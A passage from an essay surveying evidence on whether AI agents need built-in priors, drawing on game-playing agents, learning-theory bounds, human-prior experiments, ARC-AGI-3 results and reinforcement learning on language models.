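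The designers did give the agent two kinds of help, neither of which showed it how to fight. At first it could not find the enemy base often enough to learn from its wins, so they placed the two bases close together and moved them apart as it improved. They also included in its input some facts it had seen earlier in the game, such as the location of the enemy base.

The public games used the same rules and map generation as training, so mainly the opponents were new. Strength from self-play should carry over to unfamiliar opponents in this kind of game, and here it did. The results provide little evidence about whether the agent could adapt to altered rules. They also don't rule out a weakness like the one Wang and colleagues found in KataGo by training an adversary to look for one.

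DeepMind's XLand experiments varied the task much more widely. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which a generator sets the layout, the goal and the rules for what happens when objects touch. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train an agent with a memory on a vast number of these tasks. An automatic procedure favoured tasks neither too easy nor too hard for it. On tasks held out from training, the agent explored, worked out the hidden rules and improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did.

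This agent had learned the kind of strategy that works in the two-context example, where trying an action reveals which context the agent is in. Because the rules kept changing during training, it could not rely on one memorised solution and benefited from testing its guesses. But the new tasks still came from XLand's generator and shared its physics and kinds of objects. The experiment shows that the agent could adapt within a very large family of tasks, but not that it could move to a different world.

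### Does the designer of the tasks supply a prior?

A defender of priors can accept these successes and still argue that the designers put the prior into the range of tasks. An agent that maximises its average reward over a generator's contexts does what is best for someone who expects future contexts to come from that generator. The generator therefore acts as a Bayesian prior over environments. If it never produces a certain kind of road, training does not reward the agent for preparing for one.

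The best reply is that this prior describes what the world may contain and leaves the agent to learn what to do. The generator in Generals.io places mountains and bases but does not specify how to attack or defend. The Gigaflow agents learned to take turns merging without being given an example. Knowledge of the world's variety can also be much easier to obtain than knowledge of good behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), for instance, adapts a driving policy to a new city through self-play on the city's map, which requires a survey of the streets but no examples of how people drive there.

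The reply is weaker when designers choose tasks because they know where the learner goes wrong. KataGo's developer added positions with rings only after the cyclic attack had exposed the weakness, and people composed many of the chess puzzles to confuse computers. Go-Exploit avoids relying on such knowledge by taking positions from the program's own games and searches, but as a result it will seldom find a position as strange as Penrose's.

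How much the designer must know also depends on whether rules fix the full range of possible situations. The rules of Generals.io determine every map that can occur, so a designer who implements the game correctly has covered them all. No set of rules does this for city streets, so the designer has to decide which features of the world to vary and by how much, and the agent's competence beyond that range depends on how well its training happens to generalise. For open-ended tasks, someone therefore has to supply knowledge about the world, or the agent has to gather it while in use, but this knowledge need not include how to act.

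## Knowledge built into the learner

Varied training exposes a learner to what the world may contain. Designers can also build knowledge into the learner itself, through its network structure, its representation of the task or its planning method. The third premise in the case for priors is that such knowledge can supply what narrow training leaves out. Learning theory explains how it could do so, and how the wrong knowledge does harm.

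### What a prior saves and what it can cost

Suppose a learner considers a fixed set H of hypotheses, one of which is correct, and picks any hypothesis that fits all m of its training examples. If

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its choice is wrong on at most a share ε of new examples from the same source. |H| is the number of hypotheses, and ln is the natural logarithm.

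A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits all m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The table compares three sets of hypotheses for a learner that must predict a yes-or-no label from 20 binary digits, with ε and δ both set to 0.05. A parity rule predicts "yes" when an odd number of the digits it depends on are 1s.

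| Hypotheses the learner considers | Number | Examples that guarantee success |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible rule | 2^1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |
| Parity of any of the 20 digits | 1,048,576 | 338 |
| Parity of any of the first 10 digits | 1,024 | 199 |

Without a prior, the guarantee requires more examples than there are possible inputs (about a million), in line with the no-free-lunch theorems. If the designer knows that the answer is a parity rule, 338 examples are enough, and this falls to 199 if the designer is also sure that only the first ten digits matter.

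Now suppose the correct rule is the parity of digits 3 and 11. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so every rule in the smallest set is wrong half the time, however many examples the learner sees. Varied examples would at least reveal the problem, because after 20 random ones the chance that any of the 1,024 rules still fits is below 0.1%. But if digit 11 is 0 in every training example, "the parity of digit 3" fits them all, and nothing in training reveals that it is wrong whenever digit 11 is 1.

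A designer can limit the harm from a wrong hunch by favouring some hypotheses without excluding the others. In a more general version of the bound, ln(1/P) replaces ln|H|, where P is the prior probability of the correct hypothesis and the learner picks the most probable hypothesis that fits the examples. If the designer divides half of the probability among the 1,024 favoured rules and the other half among all the parity rules, the learner needs 213 examples when the hunch is right and 352 when it is wrong. This takes slightly more examples than excluding the other rules when the hunch is right, but the learner can still find the correct rule when the hunch is wrong.

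The bound does not measure how hard it is to find the right hypothesis, which was the difficulty in Nim. It also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, but a well-chosen set of hypotheses can help with examples from other sources too. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, "nobody can play on the brick" and "nobody can play in the centre" both fitted every training game. A learner that considered only rules about bricks would have learned the correct rule after training with a single brick position.

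### Taking familiar cues away from people

People bring a lot of knowledge to a new game. To measure its value, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). In it, a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same layout and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

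| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
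| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so players had been using their knowledge of what a key looks like to decide what to do. With every cue masked, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests that 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

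Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as "distinct objects are worth exploring" and "things that look alike behave alike", matter more than specific ones, such as what a ladder is for. The evidence for this is less clear than it seems, because they tested the general priors in versions of the game that had already lost other cues. Replacing the objects with plain blocks slowed players by 2.5 minutes, and adding decoys to those blocks slowed them by another 3.4. Disguising the empty space slowed players by 2.9 minutes, and also making every platform look different slowed them by another 2.9. By this measure, all four kinds of knowledge were about equally useful.

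The altered games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, the researchers trained a reinforcement learner on a smaller version. Three of the four changes made no significant difference to the learner. The fourth, which made similar things look different, nearly doubled the number of steps it took, probably because its convolutional network had a built-in assumption of visual similarity. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish this smaller game with familiar graphics and 6,500 without, while the learner needed about 4 million for either.

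The experiment shows that priors make people much faster, but it doesn't show where those priors come from. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have some notion of objects at two months, long before they recognise particular things quickly, but the players in the experiment were adults with years of experience. The experiment also gives an example of a prior that hurts performance. In a game with a visible princess and hidden rewards, 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

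### A learner that assumes objects and causes

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) kept the training narrow and changed the learner, so their experiment tests the third premise more directly. They used Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

A Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect, such as "when the ball hits a brick of this colour, a reward follows", rather than learning directly where to move the paddle. It plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Its designers built in the assumptions that the screen consists of objects, that what happens to an object depends on its own state, its near neighbours and the player's action, and that a rule learned in one place applies everywhere. The learning procedure also favours rules with few conditions. Together, these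 constraints leave far fewer hypotheses than a general network has.

The researchers compared the Schema Network with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method that has no model of the game. Both learned on ordinary Breakout layouts and then played altered games without further training. One version of A3C also received most of the object information that the Schema Network had.

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C with object information | Schema Network |
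|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on ordinary Breakout, and moving the paddle or adding a wall changed its score little. Object information helped A3C in two of the games, but A3C still did far worse than the Schema Network. The Schema Network's advantage therefore came mostly from learning how the game works and planning with that knowledge.

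In another test, hitting bricks of some colours earned a point and hitting others lost the player one. The colours were mixed together during training, but in the test the good bricks were on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 and the better version of A3C averaged 1.55. Both systems' scores varied widely between games, so this difference is less certain.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on ordinary Breakout after the same training, so some of the gap may be because A3C learned the original game poorly. They also gave the Schema Network a finished list of objects, so it didn't have to do the difficult work of finding them in the image, and their games involved no chance. They didn't test whether A3C would have done as well after training on many layouts. The results are good evidence that suitable built-in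 structure can make up for narrow training, but they don't rule out other ways of doing so.

### New board sizes, shapes and goals

Marcus predicted that AlphaZero would need retraining for a board of a different size or shape, or for a game where the aim is to lose. Later experiments tested all three changes on similar programs and got better results for size than for shape or goal.

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Train on Small, Play the Large*, replaced AlphaZero's convolutional network with a *graph network*. Each square is a node linked to the squares beside, above and below it, and one extra node is linked to every square. At each step, every node combines its own information with that of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The number of weights therefore does not depend on the size of the board. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*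 (2024) points out that such a program can learn a simpler version of a game first.

After three days of training on Othello boards of up to 8 × 8, the program beat an AlphaZero player that had trained for 30 days on the large board used in the match. The design also treats rotated and reflected boards alike, so the researchers could leave those copies out of the training data and train five times faster. These savings come from a prior that suits the games. Othello has the same rules at every board size, while chess has no standard rules for larger boards.

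The researchers' AlphaZero player was much weaker than DeepMind's, however, because they trained each program on a single graphics processor. They also improved their own program's search by having the network assess random parts of the board as well as the whole, so the network's design doesn't account for the entire gain.

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested more kinds of change. Their networks are convolutional throughout, including the layers that choose the move, so the same weights work on any board. They trained a network for 20 hours on each variant of nine games. Each network then played 300 games in each of the other variants against the network trained on that variant.

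Networks trained on a small board and then moved to a larger one often won more than half of their games, and in some cases all of them. Those moved to a smaller board usually won fewer than half. Part of this difference arises because games on small boards are quicker, so networks trained on them had gone through more rounds of learning in the same 20 hours.

Networks had much more trouble with a new board shape or winning condition, and only a few won more than a handful of games. The same was true of most transfers to a different game. The most striking exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a small form of shogi. It won 97% of its games at full shogi against a network trained on full shogi.

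The researchers then gave the transferred networks another 20 hours of training in the new game. Many did as well as or better than networks trained only in that game, although they had had twice as much training. Some remained far worse, notably those that moved to Hex from a version in which only diagonal connections count. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. These networks had learned things about connections that were wrong in Hex, and the extra training did not correct them.

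The experiment mixes built-in structure with past experience, since the networks kept the weights they had learned in the first game. To make those weights usable, Soemers and colleagues had to build in a matching of each pair of games' inputs and moves by meaning, partly by comparing the names of the pieces. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, 2023) later described the approach for a library of more than 1,000 games. The matching covers only what the pieces and moves are, so it doesn't give a network any information about a change in the goal.

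### The case for innate machinery

The structure in these experiments suits one kind of game. Marcus wants structure that would help across many tasks, and offers ten candidates based on studies of human thinking:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- the distinction between a type and its individual instances
- the capacity to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
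- a way to represent what one can do with an object
- continuity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance (a pattern keeps its identity when it moves)
- the capacity to weigh costs against benefits

Marcus later added time to his list, and thought the ability to infer other people's intentions might belong there too. Convolution already provides translational invariance, and Schema Networks have versions of objects and causality.

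Much of the list comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants have *core knowledge*. In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke names six systems: objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social relationships, approximate number, the geometry of places, and the geometry of shapes. Spelke doubts that there are many more, because an infant with many systems would struggle to tell which to use. As evidence that some abilities precede experience, Marcus cites studies in which fetuses distinguished upright faces from inverted ones and newborn chicks distinguished the movements of living things from other motion.

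In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argue that machines need an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, and should build causal models from reusable parts. They compare DeepMind's early Atari program with a professional player who practised each game for about two hours. The program trained for about 924 hours per game, yet on the game Frostbite it scored less than a tenth as much as the person. Lake and colleagues leave open whether the knowledge they describe has to be innate.

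The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals learn too quickly to have started from nothing, and that evolution supplied the rest. But the genome is too small to specify every connection in a human brain. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few. It can therefore hold only compact rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and suggests that it favours rules that work in many circumstances.

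These arguments make it very likely that animals start with useful priors, but they are weaker when applied to machines, whose circumstances differ. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which is better off already knowing how to climb than learning from its falls. Falling does no lasting harm to a simulated learner, just as crashing did none to the driving agents in Gigaflow.

Zador's argument also leaves open where a machine's priors should come from. If evolution found the wiring rules by trial and error, perhaps an automatic process could find them for machines, without a designer listing them. Marcus objects that calling evolution a kind of learning stretches the word to cover everything, and that evolution produces built-in knowledge rather than replacing it. His point about the word is fair, but whether people have to write the knowledge down still matters in practice.

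Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told Marcus in a 2017 debate that none of the ten items needed to be innate. Marcus replies that LeCun built translational invariance into convolutional networks, his best-known work, because it improved generalisation.

### The bitter lesson

The main objection to building in more knowledge comes from Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly put their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first and pleased them. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning. Sutton's examples include the deep search that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, self-play in Go, statistical methods in speech recognition, and the learned features that replaced handcrafted ones in computer vision.

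The hypothesis bound suggests why this pattern might recur. A good prior saves a fixed number of examples, which matters less as data grow, while a prior that excludes the truth limits performance however much data the learner has. In the example with 20 digits, ruling out the last ten saves at most 139 examples, which is a large share for a learner with 200 examples but irrelevant for one with a million.

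The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that learning systems still relied on human design. Convolutional networks succeeded at labelling images because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears. Marcus made the same point about AlphaZero's convolution and tree search.

Sutton can accept much of this. He recommends building in search and learning, and he acknowledges that modern vision systems use convolution. The disagreement is therefore over how specific the built-in structure should be. Sutton favours tree search but warns against knowledge as specific as Stockfish's handcrafted piece values. Marcus's list falls between the two, since objects and causes matter in almost every task but people would have to decide how to represent them. Convolution was in a similar position until networks with weaker assumptions largely replaced it in image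 recognition.

Sutton's lesson is also a generalisation from fields where data and computing power kept growing. Where examples are expensive or dangerous to collect, as with a robot that can break, a prior that reduces the number needed can remain important for much longer.

### A benchmark based on core knowledge

ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of reasoning tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, measures how efficiently a system learns games it has never seen. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no rules, list of objects or stated goal. The score compares how many actions the system takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time, and 100% means matching the human baseline on every level.

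The designers restrict the games to core knowledge, such as objects, simple geometry and counting. This keeps language and cultural knowledge from deciding the result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

When the test launched in March 2026, the best verified score for a leading AI model was 0.51%. It rose to 7.78% by July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains. The standard harness retains only the notes the model writes. With a *provider adapter*, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

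TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that its successor was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

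The systems that do well combine a pretrained language model with a memory and a way to test ideas about the rules. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules as a program, check its predictions against what had happened, and plan with it. The models scored about 99% on the public games without any change to their weights. This method resembles a Schema Network, except that the language model has to identify the objects itself.

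The harness is built-in structure too, and it can matter as much as the choice of model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the improvement came from keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long histories. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100% with a larger agent system. Smaller models also benefit, as in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), where an open model runs offline on one graphics processor and records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. That model scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

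These successes favour Sutton's view of what people should build in. The designers supplied memory and a procedure for testing hypotheses, which would be useful in almost any task, and did not need to write out a theory of objects or causes. But none of these systems started from scratch, because the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

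## Knowledge carried over from past experience

The third premise in the case for priors also covers knowledge that a program acquires in earlier training, as the language models that solved ARC-AGI-3 did. A program can get such knowledge in several ways. In *imitation*, it learns to copy recorded behaviour in the task itself, such as human games. In *pretraining*, it first learns from a large body of data broader than the task, such as text or video. It can also reuse the weights, data or behaviour of an earlier agent. In *meta-learning*, practice on many tasks improves how it learns the next one.

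Past experience can help a learner reach the same level sooner, reach a higher level than it otherwise would, or generalise. The case for priors depends mostly on generalisation, but most experiments that tried learning both from scratch and with priors measured learning speed and the level reached.

### Human games in Go and StarCraft

In Go, human games saved at most about a day of training. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero was at first weaker than the network Silver and colleagues had trained to imitate experts, but it soon overtook that network. It learned some things late in training that beginners learn early, such as ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board.

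AlphaGo Master, which began self-play from human games, also fell short of AlphaGo Zero, with an Elo rating 327 points lower. All these games were ordinary Go, so they don't show whether human data would have helped in unfamiliar conditions.

The result was very different in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command hundreds of units in real time, while seeing only part of what the opponent does. Players have about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar achieved a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

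Self-play has trouble discovering new strategies in this game. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts to build aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so learning pushes it back towards ground units. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human games. During reinforcement learning, it paid a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, much as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy. It also received rewards for following strategies taken from human games. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed:

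| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games | 1,540 |

A bot that never acts is rated 0 on this scale, and the game's own "Very Easy" bot is rated 418, so the agent without human data could hardly play. Training freely from the imitation network added only 84 points to imitation alone, and the penalty added another 380. This matches the pattern in Diplomacy.

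Human data clearly helped AlphaStar in this experiment. But the researchers used one map, one match-up and a limited number of training steps, so training from scratch might have achieved more with a longer run or a better method of exploration. Varied opponents also helped. When Vinyals and colleagues added agents designed to find weaknesses in the others, the rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824.

AlphaStar's rating came from anonymous games against people on the public server, so its skill carried over to unfamiliar opponents. The researchers did not test an agent trained without human data in these games, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the prior. They also caution that the games do not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

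### Diamonds in Minecraft

Conclusions about how much an agent can learn from scratch can depend heavily on the learning method, as Minecraft shows. To get a diamond, a player must gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. An agent that acts at random will almost never complete this sequence.

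In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used recordings of people playing. Most online videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid people to record about 2,000 hours of play with their key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer these actions from the video. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, which a second network learned to imitate.

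After further training with reinforcement learning, the imitator obtained diamonds in about 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent given the same training from random weights earned almost no reward. The researchers again penalised departures from the pretrained policy, because an agent can otherwise lose a skill before discovering its use. Using a furnace, for example, brings no benefit until the agent has iron to smelt.

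Pretraining seemed necessary for collecting diamonds until Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that their algorithm, DreamerV3, had learned to collect them without human data, starting from random weights. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Each agent they trained used a single graphics processor and found diamonds within 100 million steps.

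The comparison with DreamerV3 isn't entirely fair to the pretrained agent, which used a mouse and keyboard as a person would and had to drag items into place to make a tool. DreamerV3 could make a tool with a single action, and its version of the game let it break blocks faster. Both agents received rewards for intermediate items, so neither had to learn from the diamond reward alone.

Even so, DreamerV3 shows that the 2022 failure to learn from scratch was partly due to the particular learner used. The same could be true of AlphaStar's result. In Go and Minecraft, researchers succeeded first with human data and later without it, although that doesn't guarantee the same for other tasks.

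### Reusing earlier agents

Past experience can come from earlier training runs as well as from people. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that large projects seldom train from scratch every time. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while its developers kept changing its code and inputs. They carried over its trained weights because starting again would have cost too much. Agarwal and colleagues propose making such reuse a standard research method, which they call *reincarnating reinforcement learning*.

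In ten Atari games, an old agent that had nearly stopped improving after 200 million frames of play was trained further with newer settings. After 20 million more frames, it matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million. Including the old agent's original training, the total was 220 million frames rather than 400 million, so the saving is greatest for someone who already has the old agent. The newer settings also changed how the agent estimated future rewards, which may account for part of the gain.

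A new agent with a different network can't take over the old weights, but it can learn from the old agent's behaviour. The method that Agarwal and colleagues developed for this trains the new agent to minimise

L = L_TD − λ · Σₐ π_T(a|s) log π(a|s)

L_TD measures the error in the student's estimates of future reward. The other term is smallest when the student's policy π matches the teacher's policy π_T. The weight λ falls to zero during training, so the student's policy can eventually differ from the teacher's.

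The student trained for 10 million frames, while the teacher had trained for 400 million. The student beat its teacher in 75% of runs. A similar agent learning from scratch for 10 million frames reached about 39% of the teacher's score, on a scale where random play scores zero. In a related test with a larger student network, the student soon stopped improving if λ stayed fixed.

This seems to conflict with AlphaStar and Diplodocus, where a lasting penalty helped. The difference probably lies in what the teacher provides. In an Atari game, the student can eventually learn from the reward which of the teacher's habits are bad, so it benefits from abandoning them. In Diplomacy, the agent needs human conventions that it would never discover through self-play, and in StarCraft the penalty keeps the agent trying strategies that work only after long practice.

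In another task, where a simulated humanoid with 21 controllable joints learned to run, prior knowledge from a teacher sped up learning but did not noticeably improve final performance. The student with a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, but the student learning from scratch then caught up, and both ended at about the same level.

The other task was to steer a simulated high-altitude balloon by moving it up or down into different winds. The teacher had trained for 40 days in a larger simulator, while each new agent trained for about half a day. None of the agents trained from scratch matched the teacher. With the teacher's help, one new agent matched it and another beat it. The teacher itself did best after some extra training.

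Agarwal and colleagues attribute this last result to the teacher's experience of a broader region than the one in the test. If they are right, the prior helped because it came from earlier, varied training. It is then hard to tell whether past experience helps as a prior or only by making the training less narrow. An agent that trains broadly and then narrowly has a prior, but a similar agent without one might do equally well if it trained on everything at once.

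### Learning how to learn

An agent can also carry over a better way of learning. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, warns against confusing this with simple transfer, as when a network learns to recognise new images faster because it first trained on other images. True meta-learning, in his sense, improves the learning algorithm itself.

The XLand agent falls somewhere in between. Its designers chose the algorithm that trained it, but the agent learned how to work out the hidden rules of new tasks.

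Language models can adapt in a similar way, using examples and corrections in a conversation without changing their weights. This ability, *in-context learning*, emerged from training them to predict text. In a 2025 podcast interview (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says this training gives models both a store of facts and general procedures for solving problems. He thinks the procedures are what matter for intelligence, and that having too many facts may hold models back when they face something unlike anything on the internet.

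### Self-play that starts from a language model

Today's strongest general AI systems combine pretraining on human data with reinforcement learning. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes this as widespread practice at the leading labs. Pretraining gives a network broad knowledge and enables it to make reasonable first attempts. Reinforcement learning then improves it through rewards, such as a point for a correct answer in mathematics.

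Several such methods have "zero" in their names, but that doesn't always mean they start from scratch as AlphaZero did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), started from a language model that had already trained on a huge amount of human text. The "zero" means that it skipped the step between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model usually copies examples written by humans or machines. It learned to reason without any worked solutions to copy, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning.

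The pretrained start matters because a learner needs some successes to learn from. A model that solves 15.6% of problems succeeds about once in six attempts. A network with random weights that had to produce a particular ten-word answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would succeed about once in 10⁵⁰. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its games had to end and most had a winner, so even random play produced useful results.

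*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, comes closer to self-play. One language model invents programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The researchers supplied no human-written training problems, yet the model improved at both programming and mathematics.

A model pretrained mainly on code began 3.6 points behind a general model in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead after the same self-play. The choice of prior therefore still affected the result, even though neither model saw human-written problems during reinforcement learning.

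*SPIRAL* (2025), by Liu, Guertler and colleagues, tests most directly whether skill at games can carry over to other tasks. The researchers trained a small pretrained model by self-play on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card version of poker. They report that its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. It did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player.

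Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to three habits that the game rewards and that also help in mathematics: breaking a problem into parts, calculating expected values, and working through cases one at a time. By contrast, nothing AlphaZero learned in chess helped it with Go. The pretrained model could express its reasoning about cards and equations in the same language, so a habit that helped with one could affect the other. A network that started with random weights might also master Kuhn poker, but it would have no existing algebra skills for that training to improve.

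This is some of the best evidence that past experience can supply generalisation. But certain pretrained models improve at mathematics with almost any further training. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave random rewards to a model from the same Qwen family that *SPIRAL* used. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Other model families did not show this effect. Some of the gain from playing poker may therefore have come from drawing out skills the model already had.

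### How far such training can go

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compares models before and after the training by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

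pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original model solves one problem 20% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves both, so its average is close to 100%, while the trained model solves only the first and averages 50%.

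Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. The original models were also already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. The researchers conclude that the methods they tested made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, imitating a stronger model gave a model new ways of reasoning.

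Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a model can reach the right final answer by bad reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning helped on competition mathematics even with many attempts.

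*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, suggests that the training in earlier experiments was too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest.

The two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning cannot reward a solution that never appears in training, so a short run on one kind of problem will mainly strengthen what the model already does. A longer, more varied run gives it more chances to combine known steps in new ways. Yue and colleagues tested certain training methods on models much smaller than today's best. Their result is therefore better read as a finding about those methods than as a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to a pretrained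 model.

### What past experience costs

A learner that copies others may also copy their mistakes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. They argue that people moved beyond such ideas only by testing them against the world, and that an agent unable to do the same would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

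The example supports the need for experiments more than it supports learning from scratch. The scientists who replaced Newtonian mechanics had learned it first, and they needed it to recognise which observations did not fit. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reused agents can pass on biases and other unwanted traits, which is also a risk with human data.

Past experience can also narrow exploration, because a learner that already has a fairly good method seldom tries others. This could explain why the original models overtook the trained ones in Yue and colleagues' tests. But a prior can widen exploration too. Human games exposed AlphaStar to many strategies that self-play alone would have missed. The effect probably depends on how varied the past experience was and whether the learner can eventually stop relying on it.

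Long training can also make a network lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear method.

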